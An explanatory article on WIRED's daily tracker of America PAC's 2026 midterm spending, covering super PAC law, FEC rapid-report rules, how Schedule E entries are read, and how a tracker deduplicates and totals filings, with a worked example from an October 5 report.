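# WIRED's Daily Tracker of America PAC's Digital and Mail Spending in the 2026 Midterms

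## What WIRED tracked, and why it chose America PAC

In the fall of 2026, the American technology magazine WIRED ran an online tracker, updated daily, of spending on the US midterm elections by Elon Musk's political group, America PAC. Voters on November 3 filled every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and the tracker showed race by race where America PAC was spending. The figures came from reports that America PAC had to file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that publishes federal campaign finance reports.

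Political Wire's *Tracker Reveals Elon Musk’s Midterm Spending* (2026), a short post published on the political news site on October 7, quotes two sentences of WIRED's description of the tool. Everything below about the tool rests on those two sentences, and anything beyond them is labeled as inference. WIRED wrote that the tracker covered America PAC's midterm spending "from individual races to Musk's overall influence on the election season". It also said that the FEC processes the group's filings daily, and that the filings list all of its payments for ads, mailers and texts. The tool was therefore running by October 7, but its launch date is unclear.

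### Why outside groups may spend without limit

America PAC is a super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections but may not give money to candidates. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, a super PAC may accept money from individuals, corporations, labor unions and other PACs, and a group must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year.

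Super PACs exist to make independent expenditures. An independent expenditure is spending on a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of a federal candidate, made without coordinating with a candidate or party. A postcard urging the defeat of a named senator qualifies if the sender produced it without help from the challenger's campaign. If the two worked on it together, the postcard becomes an in-kind contribution to the challenger, as the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* explains, and super PACs may not make such contributions. The definition applies to any medium, and the FEC's *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* lists websites, newspaper ads, television ads and direct mail as examples.

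Super PACs can spend without limit because of two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that preventing corruption does not justify capping independent expenditures. The federal appeals court in Washington then applied the same reasoning to donors in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money only for independent expenditures, and the law at the time limited each donor to $5,000. A lower court had sided with the government, reasoning that donors to such a group were speaking only through a proxy and that nominally independent groups had shown in the 2004 elections that they were well placed to sell access to politicians. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the appeals court answered that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can donations to a group that does only independent spending.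 Critics of super PACs still dispute that independent spending cannot corrupt.

The appeals judges upheld the reporting rules, reasoning that voters have a legitimate interest in finding out who is behind a message about a candidate and who funded it. That part of the ruling allowed WIRED to build its tracker.

Garrett (2023), in *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for Congress, describes the agency that receives the reports as the country's civil regulator of campaign finance. It was a weakened regulator in 2026. Any decision on policy or enforcement needs four commissioners, and on December 2 there were two, both Democrats. By then, Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported, the commission had gone more than a year and a half without holding a meeting and had a backlog of over 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit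 for bringing a case. A Senate committee had just advanced two Republican nominees who would restore the quorum. (SpeechNow's own lawsuit grew out of an earlier shortage: in January 2008 the commission also had only two members and could not answer the group's request for advice.)

The FEC's lack of a quorum does not seem to have interrupted its processing of filings. Garrett (2025) noted that the remaining commissioners and staff keep the agency running, and WIRED described daily processing in October 2026. But civil enforcement stopped, so a committee that filed late or inaccurately during the midterms faced no prompt penalty from the FEC. Anyone relying on the filings, including WIRED, largely had to trust the committees' own accounts.

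### America PAC from 2024 to the midterms

America PAC was formed in May 2024. Its early donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and the Winklevoss twins, but it soon became Musk's project. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Musk had given $75 million between July and September and was the only donor that quarter. Early on, the group fired several vendors and paused its advertising, and Musk apologized online for "so many dumb things happening".

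America PAC aimed to get Donald Trump's supporters to the polls, especially first-time voters and people who seldom vote. Merica (2024), in *Elon Musk's PAC spent an estimated $200 million to help elect Trump*, attributed much of the group's importance to a March 2024 FEC ruling that allowed super PACs to coordinate door-to-door canvassing with campaigns. Trump's campaign could then rely on Musk's money for canvassing and spend its own on advertising and more targeted outreach. The $200 million in Merica's headline was an insider's estimate from the week after the election. Isenstadt (2026), in *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms*, gives a later figure of more than $260 million.

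The canvassing's effectiveness is harder to establish. America PAC has said that it knocked on more than 10 million doors, but The Guardian found paid canvassers who had claimed visits they never made. Before it built the tracker, WIRED had reported allegations that canvassers rode in the back of a rented U-Haul van and faced threats if they missed quotas they could not realistically meet. Canvassers lost their jobs after the WIRED story, and a lawsuit against America PAC followed.

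On election night in 2024, Musk talked about keeping America PAC going for the midterms. After leading the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort, for four months in 2025, he broke with Trump over the spending in the president's "big, beautiful bill" and suggested a third party to oppose the Republicans. The quarrel cooled, and by the end of 2025 Musk was giving to Republicans again. He gave $10 million to support Nate Morris, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who later left the race.

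America PAC was nearly idle through the first half of 2026. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on July 15, lists zero independent expenditures for the year to date and a bank balance of $274,171 at the end of June. The group received $2,108,162 over the six months, all but $115.50 of it from Musk, whose employer is listed as SpaceX. His second-quarter contributions were services rather than cash, mostly voter data consulting. A company called United States of America Inc. provided them, and America PAC attributed them to Musk as a partner in the company.

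Two weeks later, on July 29, Isenstadt reported that Musk would revive America PAC with a program of door-knocking, digital advertising and direct mail aimed at conservative voters, including those who tend to skip non-presidential elections. Chris Young, Musk's top political adviser and the treasurer who had signed the July filing, would run the program. Musk's representatives would not give a budget. Under the plan, America PAC would work on turnout, which would let other Republican groups focus on television.

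### Why mail and targeted ads are hard to watch

That division of labor matters to anyone trying to track the spending, because political mail is harder to monitor than television ads. Anyone watching a station can see its ads, including reporters, rival campaigns and companies that log political ads, and US broadcasters must keep public files on the political airtime they sell. A mailer reaches only the addresses on a list, plus anyone a recipient passes it on to, and no public archive routinely collects political mail.

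Digital ads fall somewhere in between. The buyer chooses who sees them, by place and often by other traits, so two neighbors may get different messages or none. In September 2024, Fortune described an America PAC ad that had been shown at least three million times on YouTube, as part of a campaign directed at voters in swing states. A voter elsewhere could easily have missed it. Meta and Google make some of this activity visible through ad libraries, which are public archives of the political ads on their platforms, with their sponsors and approximate spending. But online advertising is scattered across websites, phones, connected televisions and streaming video, and BBB National Programs' *Before the Ad Runs* says this complexity makes it harder to let voters know who is trying to influence them.

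A super PAC has to report its disbursements (any payments it makes, including overhead) and name its donors, whether it spends online or offline. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that existing campaign finance rules largely do not apply to many types of online spending. That is a little too pessimistic for super PACs, because the Brennan Center was writing about groups that hide their donors. An America PAC ad on YouTube that tells people to vote for a candidate is an independent expenditure like any other. However, the public lacks a reliable way to see the ad, and the filings do not provide one.

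When America PAC's first filings of the 2026 campaign disclosed payments in support of Republican candidates for Congress, reporters had to infer what the money had bought. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk boosts GOP spending advantage with return as 2026 juggernaut* said the payments were for what "appeared to be" mail advertising in 15 House and Senate races. *Elon Musk's super PAC starts spending to help GOP in midterms*, a CNN story carried by the Indiana station ABC57, said the payments covered printing costs and took this as a sign of direct outreach to voters. Apparently neither newsroom had seen the mail itself, whereas people usually see a television ad before they look up the spending on it.

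WIRED doesn't explain in its two sentences why it chose America PAC, so its reasons can only be guessed. Musk's gifts through the group in 2024 made him the largest individual donor in any single US election cycle, which would probably have been reason enough. WIRED had also been reporting on the group since the canvassing stories. Reading the filings daily is also more useful to readers when the money goes to mail and texts than to television ads, which they can see for themselves.

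### What the tracker covered

In the quoted description, WIRED named only America PAC and its FEC filings, which cannot show the full extent of Musk's "overall influence." Musk had given at least $90 million toward the midterms by the end of June, according to Fortune (2026), and some of it went directly to candidates for state office, including multimillion-dollar gifts to Vivek Ramaswamy's campaign for governor of Ohio and Texas governor Greg Abbott's reelection campaign. America PAC's filings do not include those gifts or reflect any influence Musk has as the owner of X. Unless WIRED used other sources that it did not mention in the quoted lines, the tracker measured only the influence Musk had through America PAC.

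It is also unclear whether the tracker counted door-knocking. Door-knocking came first in the July plan, but WIRED mentioned only ads, mailers and texts. The tracker may have included it under another heading. If not, the total could have been far below what America PAC spent on its whole campaign, since canvassing was the core of the group's work in 2024.

America PAC is connected to artificial intelligence through its donor, Elon Musk. In February 2026 SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI, Musk's AI company (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*), so Musk both funds America PAC and heads a major AI developer. That does not make America PAC an AI-industry group, and the plan Isenstadt described was about Republican turnout, with no mention of AI policy. The industry has its own super PACs, including Leading the Future, and nothing in WIRED's description suggests that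 the tool followed them. A separate website with no named author, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), tracked them and also promised daily updates.

It is unclear how WIRED sorted the payments. An entry for "printing" could reasonably be guessed to be mail, but a payment to a consulting firm might cover texts, online ads or both. It is also unclear how WIRED handled corrections. Committees may amend their reports, and a careless count can include the same payment twice. Nor is it clear whether WIRED kept updating the tracker after November 3, although the records continued past that date. The standard FEC form has a box for a report due 30 days after a general election.

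## How a mailing or digital ad becomes a public record

America PAC files regular reports with the FEC only a few times a year. WIRED updated its tracker daily, so it presumably relied mostly on 24/48-hour reports, which are notices of independent expenditures due within 24 or 48 hours, depending on how near the election is. Committees file them on Schedule E, the FEC form that lists independent expenditures one by one.

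### When a committee has to report

Under the FEC's rules, a committee "makes" an independent expenditure on the day it distributes the message to the public. For postcards, that is presumably the day they enter the mail. A super PAC that plans to send postcards to voters in a House district therefore doesn't yet owe a rapid report when it signs a contract with a printer or pays a deposit. For yard signs, hats and buttons, a committee may choose any reasonable date starting from the day it receives the goods.

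The reporting deadline depends on when a mailing or ad is distributed, but a report is due only if the committee has spent enough on the race. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, the threshold is $10,000 in a calendar year through the 20th day before an election, and the FEC must receive the report by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the second day after distribution. After that, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline is 11:59 p.m. on the day after distribution. For the 2026 general election, the change came on October 15, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*. A committee that sent one large mailing on October 14 and another on October 15 therefore had to report both by the end of October 16.

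A committee adds up its spending on both sides of a race to see whether it has reached the threshold. Money spent praising a House candidate counts together with money spent attacking the candidate's opponent, but separately from money spent on a Senate race in the same state. Primaries and general elections also count separately. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires committees to include money promised under enforceable contracts, even oral ones, as well as money paid. After the first report, the committee must file a new one each time it spends another $10,000 on the race, or another $1,000 in the final weeks.

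A filing from another group illustrates that the reporting deadline runs from the date a message is distributed, not the date it is paid for. American Mission, an AI-industry super PAC, paid a media firm on June 5 and June 8, 2026, for messages naming Kevin Hern, a candidate in Oklahoma. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, lists June 9 as the distribution date for both expenditures. If the deadline had run from the June 5 payment, even a 48-hour report would have been due on June 7.

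Committees can also file early. In September 2024, America PAC reported a mailing four days before its distribution date. Martinez (2026) noted in *Elon Musk's Super PAC Dumped $800K Into Battleground Races in August* that the PAC's September 2 filing in 2026 included two outlays planned for September 10. The public record may therefore include messages that no voter has received yet.

Some spending never appears in a rapid report. A committee can leave its spending on a race for its next regular report if the total stays under the threshold, or if the material is first distributed after the 24-hour reporting period, which ended on November 1. For example, a text message first sent on November 2 or on Election Day did not require a rapid report, whatever it cost.

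### One mailing and one digital ad

At 9:44 p.m. on October 5, 2026, America PAC filed a 46-page report. Its first entry is a payment to Caliber Contact, a company in Alexandria, Virginia, for what was evidently a mailing about David Valadao, the Republican congressman from California's 22nd district. Three pages later comes a payment to IMGE LLC, in Washington, DC, for digital media naming Matt Dunlap, a candidate in Maine's 2nd district. America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) gives these details:

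| Schedule E field | Valadao entry | Dunlap entry |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Caliber Contact | IMGE LLC |
| Amount | $28,001.36 | $41,204.11 |
| Purpose | Printing/postage | Digital media |
| Date of public distribution | October 3 | October 5 |
| Date of disbursement or obligation | October 5 | October 5 |
| Office | House, California's 22nd district | House, Maine's 2nd district |
| Year-to-date figure | $264,407.87 | $339,482.06 |

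Of the two dates in America PAC's Valadao filing, October 3 must be the distribution date. The dates are easy to confuse because people usually expect a buyer to pay for printing before the mail goes out, and because copying the text out of the PDF separates the dates from their labels. *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed by AFP Action, the super PAC of the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, has only one date per entry, in the same position as October 3 in America PAC's filing. The FEC's *24-hour reports* allows committees to leave the payment date blank if they don't know it, but makes no such allowance for the distribution date. October 3 also fits the deadline, since the report on a mailing distributed that day was due by 11:59 p.m. on October 5, and America PAC filed a little over two hours before that.

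The October 5 date doesn't show whether Caliber Contact had received any money, because the box covers both payments and commitments to pay. Every entry on the report's opening pages has October 5, the day of filing, in that box. The opening pages of a September 2024 filing, signed by a different treasurer, follow the same pattern, so America PAC may simply enter the filing date there. The distribution date is a better guide to when voters saw a message.

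News stories don't always make clear which date they are using. Martinez reported that the September 2 filing covered spending from August 18 to August 31. If August 18 was a distribution date, and America PAC had already spent $10,000 on that race, the report was due on August 20. But August 18 could also be a payment date, or the first sums could have been too small to require a report. Without both the payment and distribution dates, readers can't tell whether America PAC filed late.

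#### Whom the money was meant to help

The candidate field lists the person the message was about, who may not be the person America PAC wanted to win. Dunlap is a Democrat, and America PAC was spending to elect Republicans, so the $41,204.11 presumably paid for ads against him. Schedule E has "support" and "oppose" boxes to make this clear. Anyone who sorts the entries by name and ignores those boxes could list Dunlap among the candidates Musk was helping.

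Each entry can name only one candidate, even when a message compares two. America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2024) lists two payments of $86,268.75 to Blitz Canvassing in Valadao's previous race, one naming Valadao and the other naming Rudy Salas, his Democratic opponent. America PAC most likely split one canvassing bill in half to report both candidates. The filing also shows that door-knocking can appear on Schedule E, so if WIRED left canvassing out of its 2026 tracker, it was not because the form excludes it.

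Both of those entries have a year-to-date figure of $172,537.50, the sum of the two payments. The year-to-date figure is the running total a committee reports for its spending on a race in the calendar year, including money spent for or against any candidate. The $264,407.87 in the 2026 entry is therefore America PAC's total for the race so far that year, which may include more than the money it spent praising Valadao. It excludes spending by other groups.

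The opening pages of the October 5 report contain three entries for Valadao's race: the $28,001.36 for printing and postage, $8,565 for printing, and then $28,001.36 again under a different transaction number. All three list the same year-to-date figure, apparently because America PAC calculated the total for the race once and copied it onto each line instead of updating it after each payment. Anyone adding up the entries therefore can't tell from that figure alone whether the second $28,001.36 was another mailing or an accidental repeat.

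The amount is precise to the cent, but it covers whatever the committee bought from that payee for that message. A reader can't tell from $28,001.36 how many households received the mailing, or which ones.

#### From the treasurer to the public

To file electronically, the treasurer types their name on the form and certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent of any candidate or party. Chris Young did this for the October 5 report. The certification's wording covers independence but does not mention the purpose or amount of the spending.

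The FEC stamps each report with the date and time of filing and numbers its pages. Reports can become public quickly, and Martinez's article on the September 2 filing came out the same evening. A tracker could therefore add a new report within a day, at least when the FEC's systems were running normally.

### What "printing" and "digital media" leave out

The committee writes the purpose line itself. The FEC's general test for any disbursement is whether an outsider could easily tell why the committee made the payment from the recipient's name and the stated purpose. The FEC's *Purposes of disbursement* gives "printing", "postage" and "media" as examples of acceptable wording, and "voter contact", "outreach" and "consulting" as examples that are too vague.

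A committee can meet this low standard by writing only "printing". The FEC also accepts "door hangers", "palm cards" and "direct mail services", any of which would give a much better idea of what a voter received. The $8,565 entry in Valadao's race, for example, could be for a mailing whose postage America PAC reported on another line, or for leaflets that canvassers left at people's doors. The $28,001.36 entries are easier to interpret because they mention postage.

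"Digital media" is even vaguer, since the Dunlap entry doesn't show whether the ad was a video or a banner, where it ran, for how long, or which voters saw it. A purpose line can also combine different kinds of spending. American Mission described $101,980.44 of its June spending as "media placement / text messages", without dividing the sum between the two. Anyone sorting payments by type would have to guess at the split or leave the sum whole.

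The form has a box for a category code, but the code adds little information. AFP Action entered 004, the code for advertising, which covers radio, television and print advertising and production costs (FEC, 2016). America PAC's entries on the opening pages of the October 5 report have no code.

#### Payees who pass the money on

The payee is the company that America PAC paid or agreed to pay, and that company may have passed much of the money on to others. A mail firm may hire a printer and buy postage. A digital agency usually buys advertising space from a platform and keeps a fee. If IMGE did that, some of the $41,204.11 went to companies that the entry doesn't name, and Schedule E has no line for the agency's share.

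The FEC's *Interpretive rule on reporting ultimate payees of political committee disbursements* (2013) covers three situations in which a committee must name the final recipient: when the committee reimburses someone who paid a bill with their own money, when it pays off a credit card, and when a candidate uses personal money to pay the campaign's expenses. The rule does not cover an ordinary vendor hiring another company.

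Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for stronger disclosure, argues that a committee must name the final recipient of a payment if the intermediary is not truly separate from the committee or merely passes payments along. The group's *Challenging the FEC's Dismissal of Campaign Finance Disclosure Violations* describes its 2020 complaint against Trump's reelection campaign and an associated fundraising committee. The group accused them of routing hundreds of millions of dollars through two firms with close ties to the campaign, without naming the vendors and staff who ultimately received the money. The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, but three of the six commissioners refused, which was enough to block it. The FEC therefore dismissed the complaint, and Campaign Legal Center sued.

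This is one side's account of a legal dispute, and nothing in the October 5 entries suggests that Caliber Contact or IMGE was that kind of intermediary. But the case shows how hard it can be to make a committee disclose more than the first payee. The FEC had no quorum in the fall of 2026, so it couldn't have opened an investigation.

#### When a committee doesn't call an ad an independent expenditure

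A committee also makes the first decision about whether an ad belongs on Schedule E. If it treats the ad as an ordinary operating cost, it doesn't file a rapid report, and the payment appears only in its periodic report, which is a regular, full account of its receipts and spending.

Campaign Legal Center, an outside group, accused another super PAC, Last Best Place PAC, of doing this with ads that expressly urged the election or defeat of a candidate. The FEC dismissed that complaint too. Campaign Legal Center challenged the dismissal as arbitrary and contrary to law, and a federal district court ruled in its favor on June 26, 2025, according to the FEC's summary of the case. The group had compared the ads with the filings, which is harder to do with mail.

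### The same spending, listed again

A committee has to report each independent expenditure in its next periodic report. The FEC's *Disseminating & paying for IEs in the same reporting period* makes clear that this includes spending the committee has already disclosed in 24/48-hour reports. The later list should be more complete because it also covers spending below the thresholds for rapid reporting.

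America PAC files quarterly, so its third-quarter report was due on October 15. The Valadao mailing went out on October 3, too late for that report. The FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)* required groups like America PAC to file another report by October 22, covering October 1 to 14. That report should have been the second to list the mailing. Spending from October 15 to November 23 went into a report due on December 3.

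Periodic reports also name donors, for which Schedule E has no field. Political Wire's *‘Pop-Up’ Super PACs Spend Record Sums* (2026) quotes CNBC as reporting that rapid reports show how much a group spent and which candidates it supported or opposed, while donors' names come out less often. Before the election, America PAC's periodic reports had to cover gifts received through October 14. Later gifts did not have to appear in them until December 3.

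The two listings of a payment may show different amounts if the committee doesn't know the final cost of a message when the message goes out. The committee then has to estimate the cost in the rapid report and mark the figure as an estimate. Once it has paid the bill, it reports the actual amount on Schedule E with a note that the earlier figure was an estimate.

Payments made in advance are more confusing. Suppose a committee pays for a mailing in late September but sends it in October. Under the FEC's instructions, the committee first lists the payment as an operating expense on a different form, Schedule B. When the mailing goes out, the committee adds it to Schedule E and enters a negative amount on Schedule B, so the money doesn't count twice in its total disbursements. The FEC's *Paying for an IE first and disseminating in a later reporting period* illustrates the first step with a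 $13,000 entry, labeled as a pre-payment, for a television ad.

When a committee has ordered but not yet paid for a message that will go out in a later reporting period, it lists the obligation as a debt on Schedule D. Once the message goes out, the committee reports it on Schedule E, even if the bill is unpaid. The committee keeps listing the debt until it has paid in full, and it also reports the payments on Schedule E. A single mailing can therefore appear in several places over several months, and only some of those entries represent new spending.

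## How daily filings are turned into totals

To count each mailing or ad once in these overlapping records, a daily tracker has to fetch new filings, keep only the latest version of each, remove repeats, assign every entry to a race and a type of media, and add up the amounts. WIRED's code may have differed from this general method.

Guardrails Action's *Musk Money Watch*, another website that followed America PAC, does describe its method. It lists the races in which America PAC spent money, the candidates the PAC was trying to elect, and a running total for each race. The page is headed "Elon Musk Total 2026 Cycle Spending", but it counts only America PAC's independent expenditures and leaves out, for example, Musk's gifts to candidates for governor.

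It is unclear who runs Guardrails Action. A notice on the site says only that the group paid for it and that no candidate authorized it. The group is plainly hostile to Musk, since the caption of the site's preview image likens a gesture he made in January 2025 to a Nazi salute. But anyone can check the site's numbers against the same public data, so the hostility matters less for the numbers than for the wording around them.

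A super PAC with a similar name, Guardrails Alliance, wants stronger rules on AI. According to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026), it launched in June with money from tech employees, labor unions and parents, and the Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix are behind it. It may be connected to Guardrails Action, since political organizations often have sister groups with similar names, but neither that article nor Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026) mentions Guardrails Action. Curi reported that the super PAC's first general-election ads would target Jay Feely, a Republican running for the House in Arizona. America PAC was paying for printing in the same race, presumably to help Feely.

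### Raw and processed filings

Musk Money Watch gets its data from OpenFEC, the FEC's application programming interface (API). An API lets a program request data directly, so nobody has to copy numbers from each PDF. The site requests only America PAC's Schedule E entries from 24/48-hour reports in the 2026 election cycle, using the PAC's FEC committee number, C00879510.

The FEC offers electronic filings in two forms. It releases raw data, the entries as the committee submitted them, in real time. Processed data come later, after the agency has worked through the filing and coded it. The API's main data update nightly. Guardrails Action says its site uses the most recent version of each filing and adds raw filings that FEC staff have not yet processed.

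Whether a tracker uses raw filings or processed data can decide which day a payment first appears in it. A tracker that read raw filings could probably have included America PAC's October 5 report that same night, while one that used only processed data would have had to wait for a nightly update. WIRED's remark about daily processing might mean that it used processed data, but the remark is too brief to be sure. In a study of how people use its filing system, the FEC found that committees' data-entry errors add to its staff's workload and can also delay publication.

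The API provides raw data for only four months. By mid-January 2027, a tracker that relied only on that data and had not saved copies would have lost America PAC's filings from early September.

A candidate's name can be written differently in different sources. America PAC's October 5 report lists "Feely, Thomas, James" for the candidate Curi calls Jay Feely, and a program that matched names across sources could treat the two names as different people. Matching by the FEC's candidate ID number avoids this problem, but according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures file description*, committees supply the number themselves and may leave it out. The tracker then has to rely on the name, state and district.

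A tracker can also lose entries while downloading them. The API returns at most 100 at a time, and to get the next batch, the program has to give the position of the last entry it received. It should also give that entry's value in the sort column, such as the payment date. Otherwise, some entries may be left out, according to *fec_get_schedules_schedule_e*, the documentation for a software tool that queries the API. The total would then be too low, with no error message. The API gives only approximate counts for large sets of results, so checking the number of entries doesn't help much. The program has to keep requesting batches until no more entries come back.

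### Amended reports and double listings

When a committee amends a report, the FEC's downloadable file of independent expenditures keeps the original entries alongside the new ones, so adding up the whole file gives an inflated total. The FEC suggests sorting the entries by spender, date and candidate. Users can then look for repeated dates and amounts and check which entries came from an amendment.

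The FEC also labels each 24/48-hour report as a current, past or unknown version, according to its *Version methodology*. Musk Money Watch requests only the most recent versions, but the API always returns unknown ones too. A report can be labeled unknown if a committee mistakenly submits a correction to an earlier report as a new filing. If America PAC had made this mistake with its October 5 report, a tracker might have counted 46 pages of spending twice.

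The FEC leaves users to judge the unknown versions. A program can match a properly labeled electronic amendment to the filing it replaces because the amendment includes that filing's number. A correction labeled as new lacks this number, so someone has to compare the entries.

*About This Tracker*, from the AI and politics publication Transformer, describes a similar tool for PACs with ties to the AI industry. The tool collects filings from the API every six hours and automatically replaces earlier versions with amended ones. This should work well as long as committees label their amendments correctly.

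Even if a committee never amends anything, a tracker has to avoid counting the same spending twice, because the next periodic report repeats what was in the 24/48-hour reports. The FEC does this by leaving 24/48-hour reports out of the API's totals for each candidate, but that makes the totals too slow for a daily tracker. America PAC's October 3 mailing about David Valadao, for example, would not have been included until the group filed the report due on October 22. Musk Money Watch instead uses only the 24/48-hour reports.

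A tracker can also combine the two kinds of report, using periodic reports for the period they cover and 24/48-hour reports for everything since. Sunlight Labs' *Real-Time Federal Campaign Finance API*, an older tool, had a field for this purpose that showed whether a later amendment or a periodic report had superseded a filing. Dividing the records by date is simpler than matching individual payments. A program that compared only amounts would treat an estimate in a 24/48-hour report and the final cost in a periodic report as separate payments if the amounts differed.

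### Eight entries from October 5

The first four pages of America PAC's October 5 report contain eight entries. All but the last are payments to Caliber Contact.

| Transaction number | Candidate and House district | Purpose | Amount | Year-to-date figure for the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE24.1822 | Valadao, California 22 | Printing/postage | $28,001.36 | $264,407.87 |
| SE24.1823 | Feely, Arizona 1 | Printing | $12,220.20 | $353,607.53 |
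| SE24.1824 | Ciscomani, Arizona 6 | Printing | $12,220.20 | $345,879.73 |
| SE24.1827 | Valadao, California 22 | Printing | $8,565.00 | $264,407.87 |
| SE24.1828 | Evans, Colorado 8 | Printing | $9,820.00 | $199,291.63 |
| SE24.1829 | Braun, Washington 3 | Printing | $9,150.00 | $326,491.25 |
| SE24.1830 | Valadao, California 22 | Printing/postage | $28,001.36 | $264,407.87 |
| SE24.1831 | Dunlap, Maine 2 | Digital media | $41,204.11 | $339,482.06 |

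The payments add up to $149,182.23. Printing and postage account for $107,978.12 of this, and digital media for $41,204.11, or 27.6%. But the $28,001.36 payment for Valadao's race appears twice, as entries SE24.1822 and SE24.1830. If the second entry is a repeat, the total falls to $121,180.87 and the digital share rises to 34.0%.

#### One mailing or two

A program can't determine whether the two entries are separate mailings or one mailing entered twice. They have the same payee, dates, amount, purpose and candidate, so a program that removes exact matches would delete one of them. Their transaction numbers differ, but filing software would probably give a duplicate entry a new number too. The FEC's version labels don't help, because both entries are in the same report. The form's subtotals include both payments, but each is only the sum of the entries on that page.

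Identical amounts are not very suspicious in themselves, since two different postcards to the same list of households could easily cost the same. The report also has two payments of $12,220.20 to Caliber Contact, one for Feely's race and one for Juan Ciscomani's, in a different Arizona district. A program that matched payments by amount and date but ignored the candidates would delete one of those too, probably by mistake.

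Caliber Contact's invoices would settle the question. Two different postcards from the same days would be strong evidence of two mailings, and a later amendment by America PAC removing one of the payments would point to an error. The easiest check is the periodic report covering October 1 to 14. If it lists the payment only once, the rapid report probably repeated it.

Two listings in the periodic report would be weaker evidence, because an error can carry over from one report to the other. The FEC's *48-hour reports* explains that users of FECFile, the agency's filing software, select independent expenditures from a list of all the committee's transactions and add them to the rapid report. If America PAC used similar software and someone had entered the mailing twice, both entries could appear in both reports.

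The year-to-date figures offer another way to check whether America PAC counted the possible repeat. The three Valadao entries add up to $64,567.72, or $36,566.36 without it. If they were America PAC's only new spending on the race since its previous report, that report should show a year-to-date figure of $199,840.15 if America PAC counted both payments, or $227,841.51 if it counted one. The figure would show which it did, but it wouldn't prove that there were two mailings.

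#### What counts as mail

The choice of categories matters even more in this example. Only the two $28,001.36 entries mention postage, and the other five print entries may not all be for mail. If a tracker counts all seven as mail, mail makes up 72.4% of the total. If it counts only the entries that mention postage, the share is 37.5%, or 23.1% if it also removes the possible repeat. A category called "print" would avoid the guesswork, though readers might find it less informative than "mailers", the word WIRED used.

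These percentages cover only the first eight entries in a 46-page report that, at two entries to a page, has room for 92. Those eight are not a random sample. The payments to Caliber Contact come first and the only digital payment comes last, so the later pages may well contain a much larger share of digital spending.

The form also has a line for the total of all the entries in a report. Someone building a tracker can compare this total with their own sum to check that they haven't missed any entries. But the check won't catch a payment listed twice if the committee also counted it twice in the total.

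### Adding payments or reading the running totals

A tracker that only needs a total for each race can skip most of this work. Guardrails Action says Musk Money Watch takes the year-to-date figure from America PAC's most recent Schedule E entry for each race.

The tracker must count each race's figure only once. All three Valadao entries show the same $264,407.87, so adding them would give $793,223.61 for the race, three times what America PAC reported. Adding the figures in all eight entries gives $2,357,975.81, while counting each of the six races once gives $1,829,160.07.

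A tracker that uses the year-to-date figure correctly could start in October and still get the year's reported spending on a race from a single entry. Downloading the same report twice doesn't change the total, which is especially useful for Musk Money Watch because it combines raw and processed data and could briefly receive the same filing in both forms. Periodic reports don't cause double counting either, because the tracker never adds their payments to those in the rapid reports.

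But the figure doesn't separate mail from digital ads. If WIRED showed separate totals for ads, mailers and texts, it must have added up individual payments, at least for those categories. Musk Money Watch also has to use individual entries to identify the candidates America PAC wanted to elect. The Dunlap entry, for instance, can supply the running total for Maine's 2nd district but doesn't name the Republican America PAC was presumably trying to help.

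The year-to-date figure also depends on the committee's arithmetic. If America PAC entered one Valadao mailing twice, its software may have counted both entries in the $264,407.87. Readers could notice the two identical lines in a tracker that lists individual payments, but not in one that shows only the running total.

Amendments can cause errors in both methods. A tracker that adds payments counts them twice if it fails to discard the old version of a report. A tracker that uses running totals needs a rule for which entry is the most recent. Suppose America PAC had amended an early September report in late October and left the September running totals unchanged. The amended report would be the newest filing, so a tracker that went by filing date would show a sudden drop in spending. Using the highest figure for each race would prevent this, but it would also miss any correction that lowered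 the total.

Primaries and general elections have separate running totals, so a tracker that keeps only the latest figure for each district will drop the money spent on the primary. The same can happen when a district holds a special election to fill a vacancy and a regular election in the same year. Musk Money Watch marks special elections with an asterisk, which suggests that it lists them separately. A tracker that adds up payments can include all of these elections, but it has to label them correctly to show what America PAC spent on each.

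The year-to-date figure also resets to zero every January. If a super PAC spent $50,000 on a Senate race in December 2025 and $30,000 in 2026, its latest figure would be $30,000, even though it had spent $80,000 over the two-year election cycle. Musk Money Watch calls its figures "cycle spending" but defines them as calendar-year totals, so the label would be wrong for any race in which America PAC spent money in both years. Adding up payments from the whole cycle avoids this problem.

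A careful tracker would use both methods and compare the results for each race, after allowing for primaries and spending in earlier years. If the payments add up to more than the committee's own figure, the tracker has probably counted an old version of a report or counted a payment twice. If they add up to less, it may have missed a filing, or the committee may have made some payments too small to require a rapid report.

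## What the filings showed about America PAC's spending

The amounts below come from America PAC's filings and news stories about them, not from WIRED's tracker, because the WIRED passage that Political Wire quoted contains no spending figures. Each figure needs its date because the totals rose fast.

### The first report

America PAC's first independent expenditures of the 2026 campaign became public on the evening of September 2. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 payments totaling $800,475.74. The average payment was about $18,200, and the smallest was $500, for Thomas Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey.

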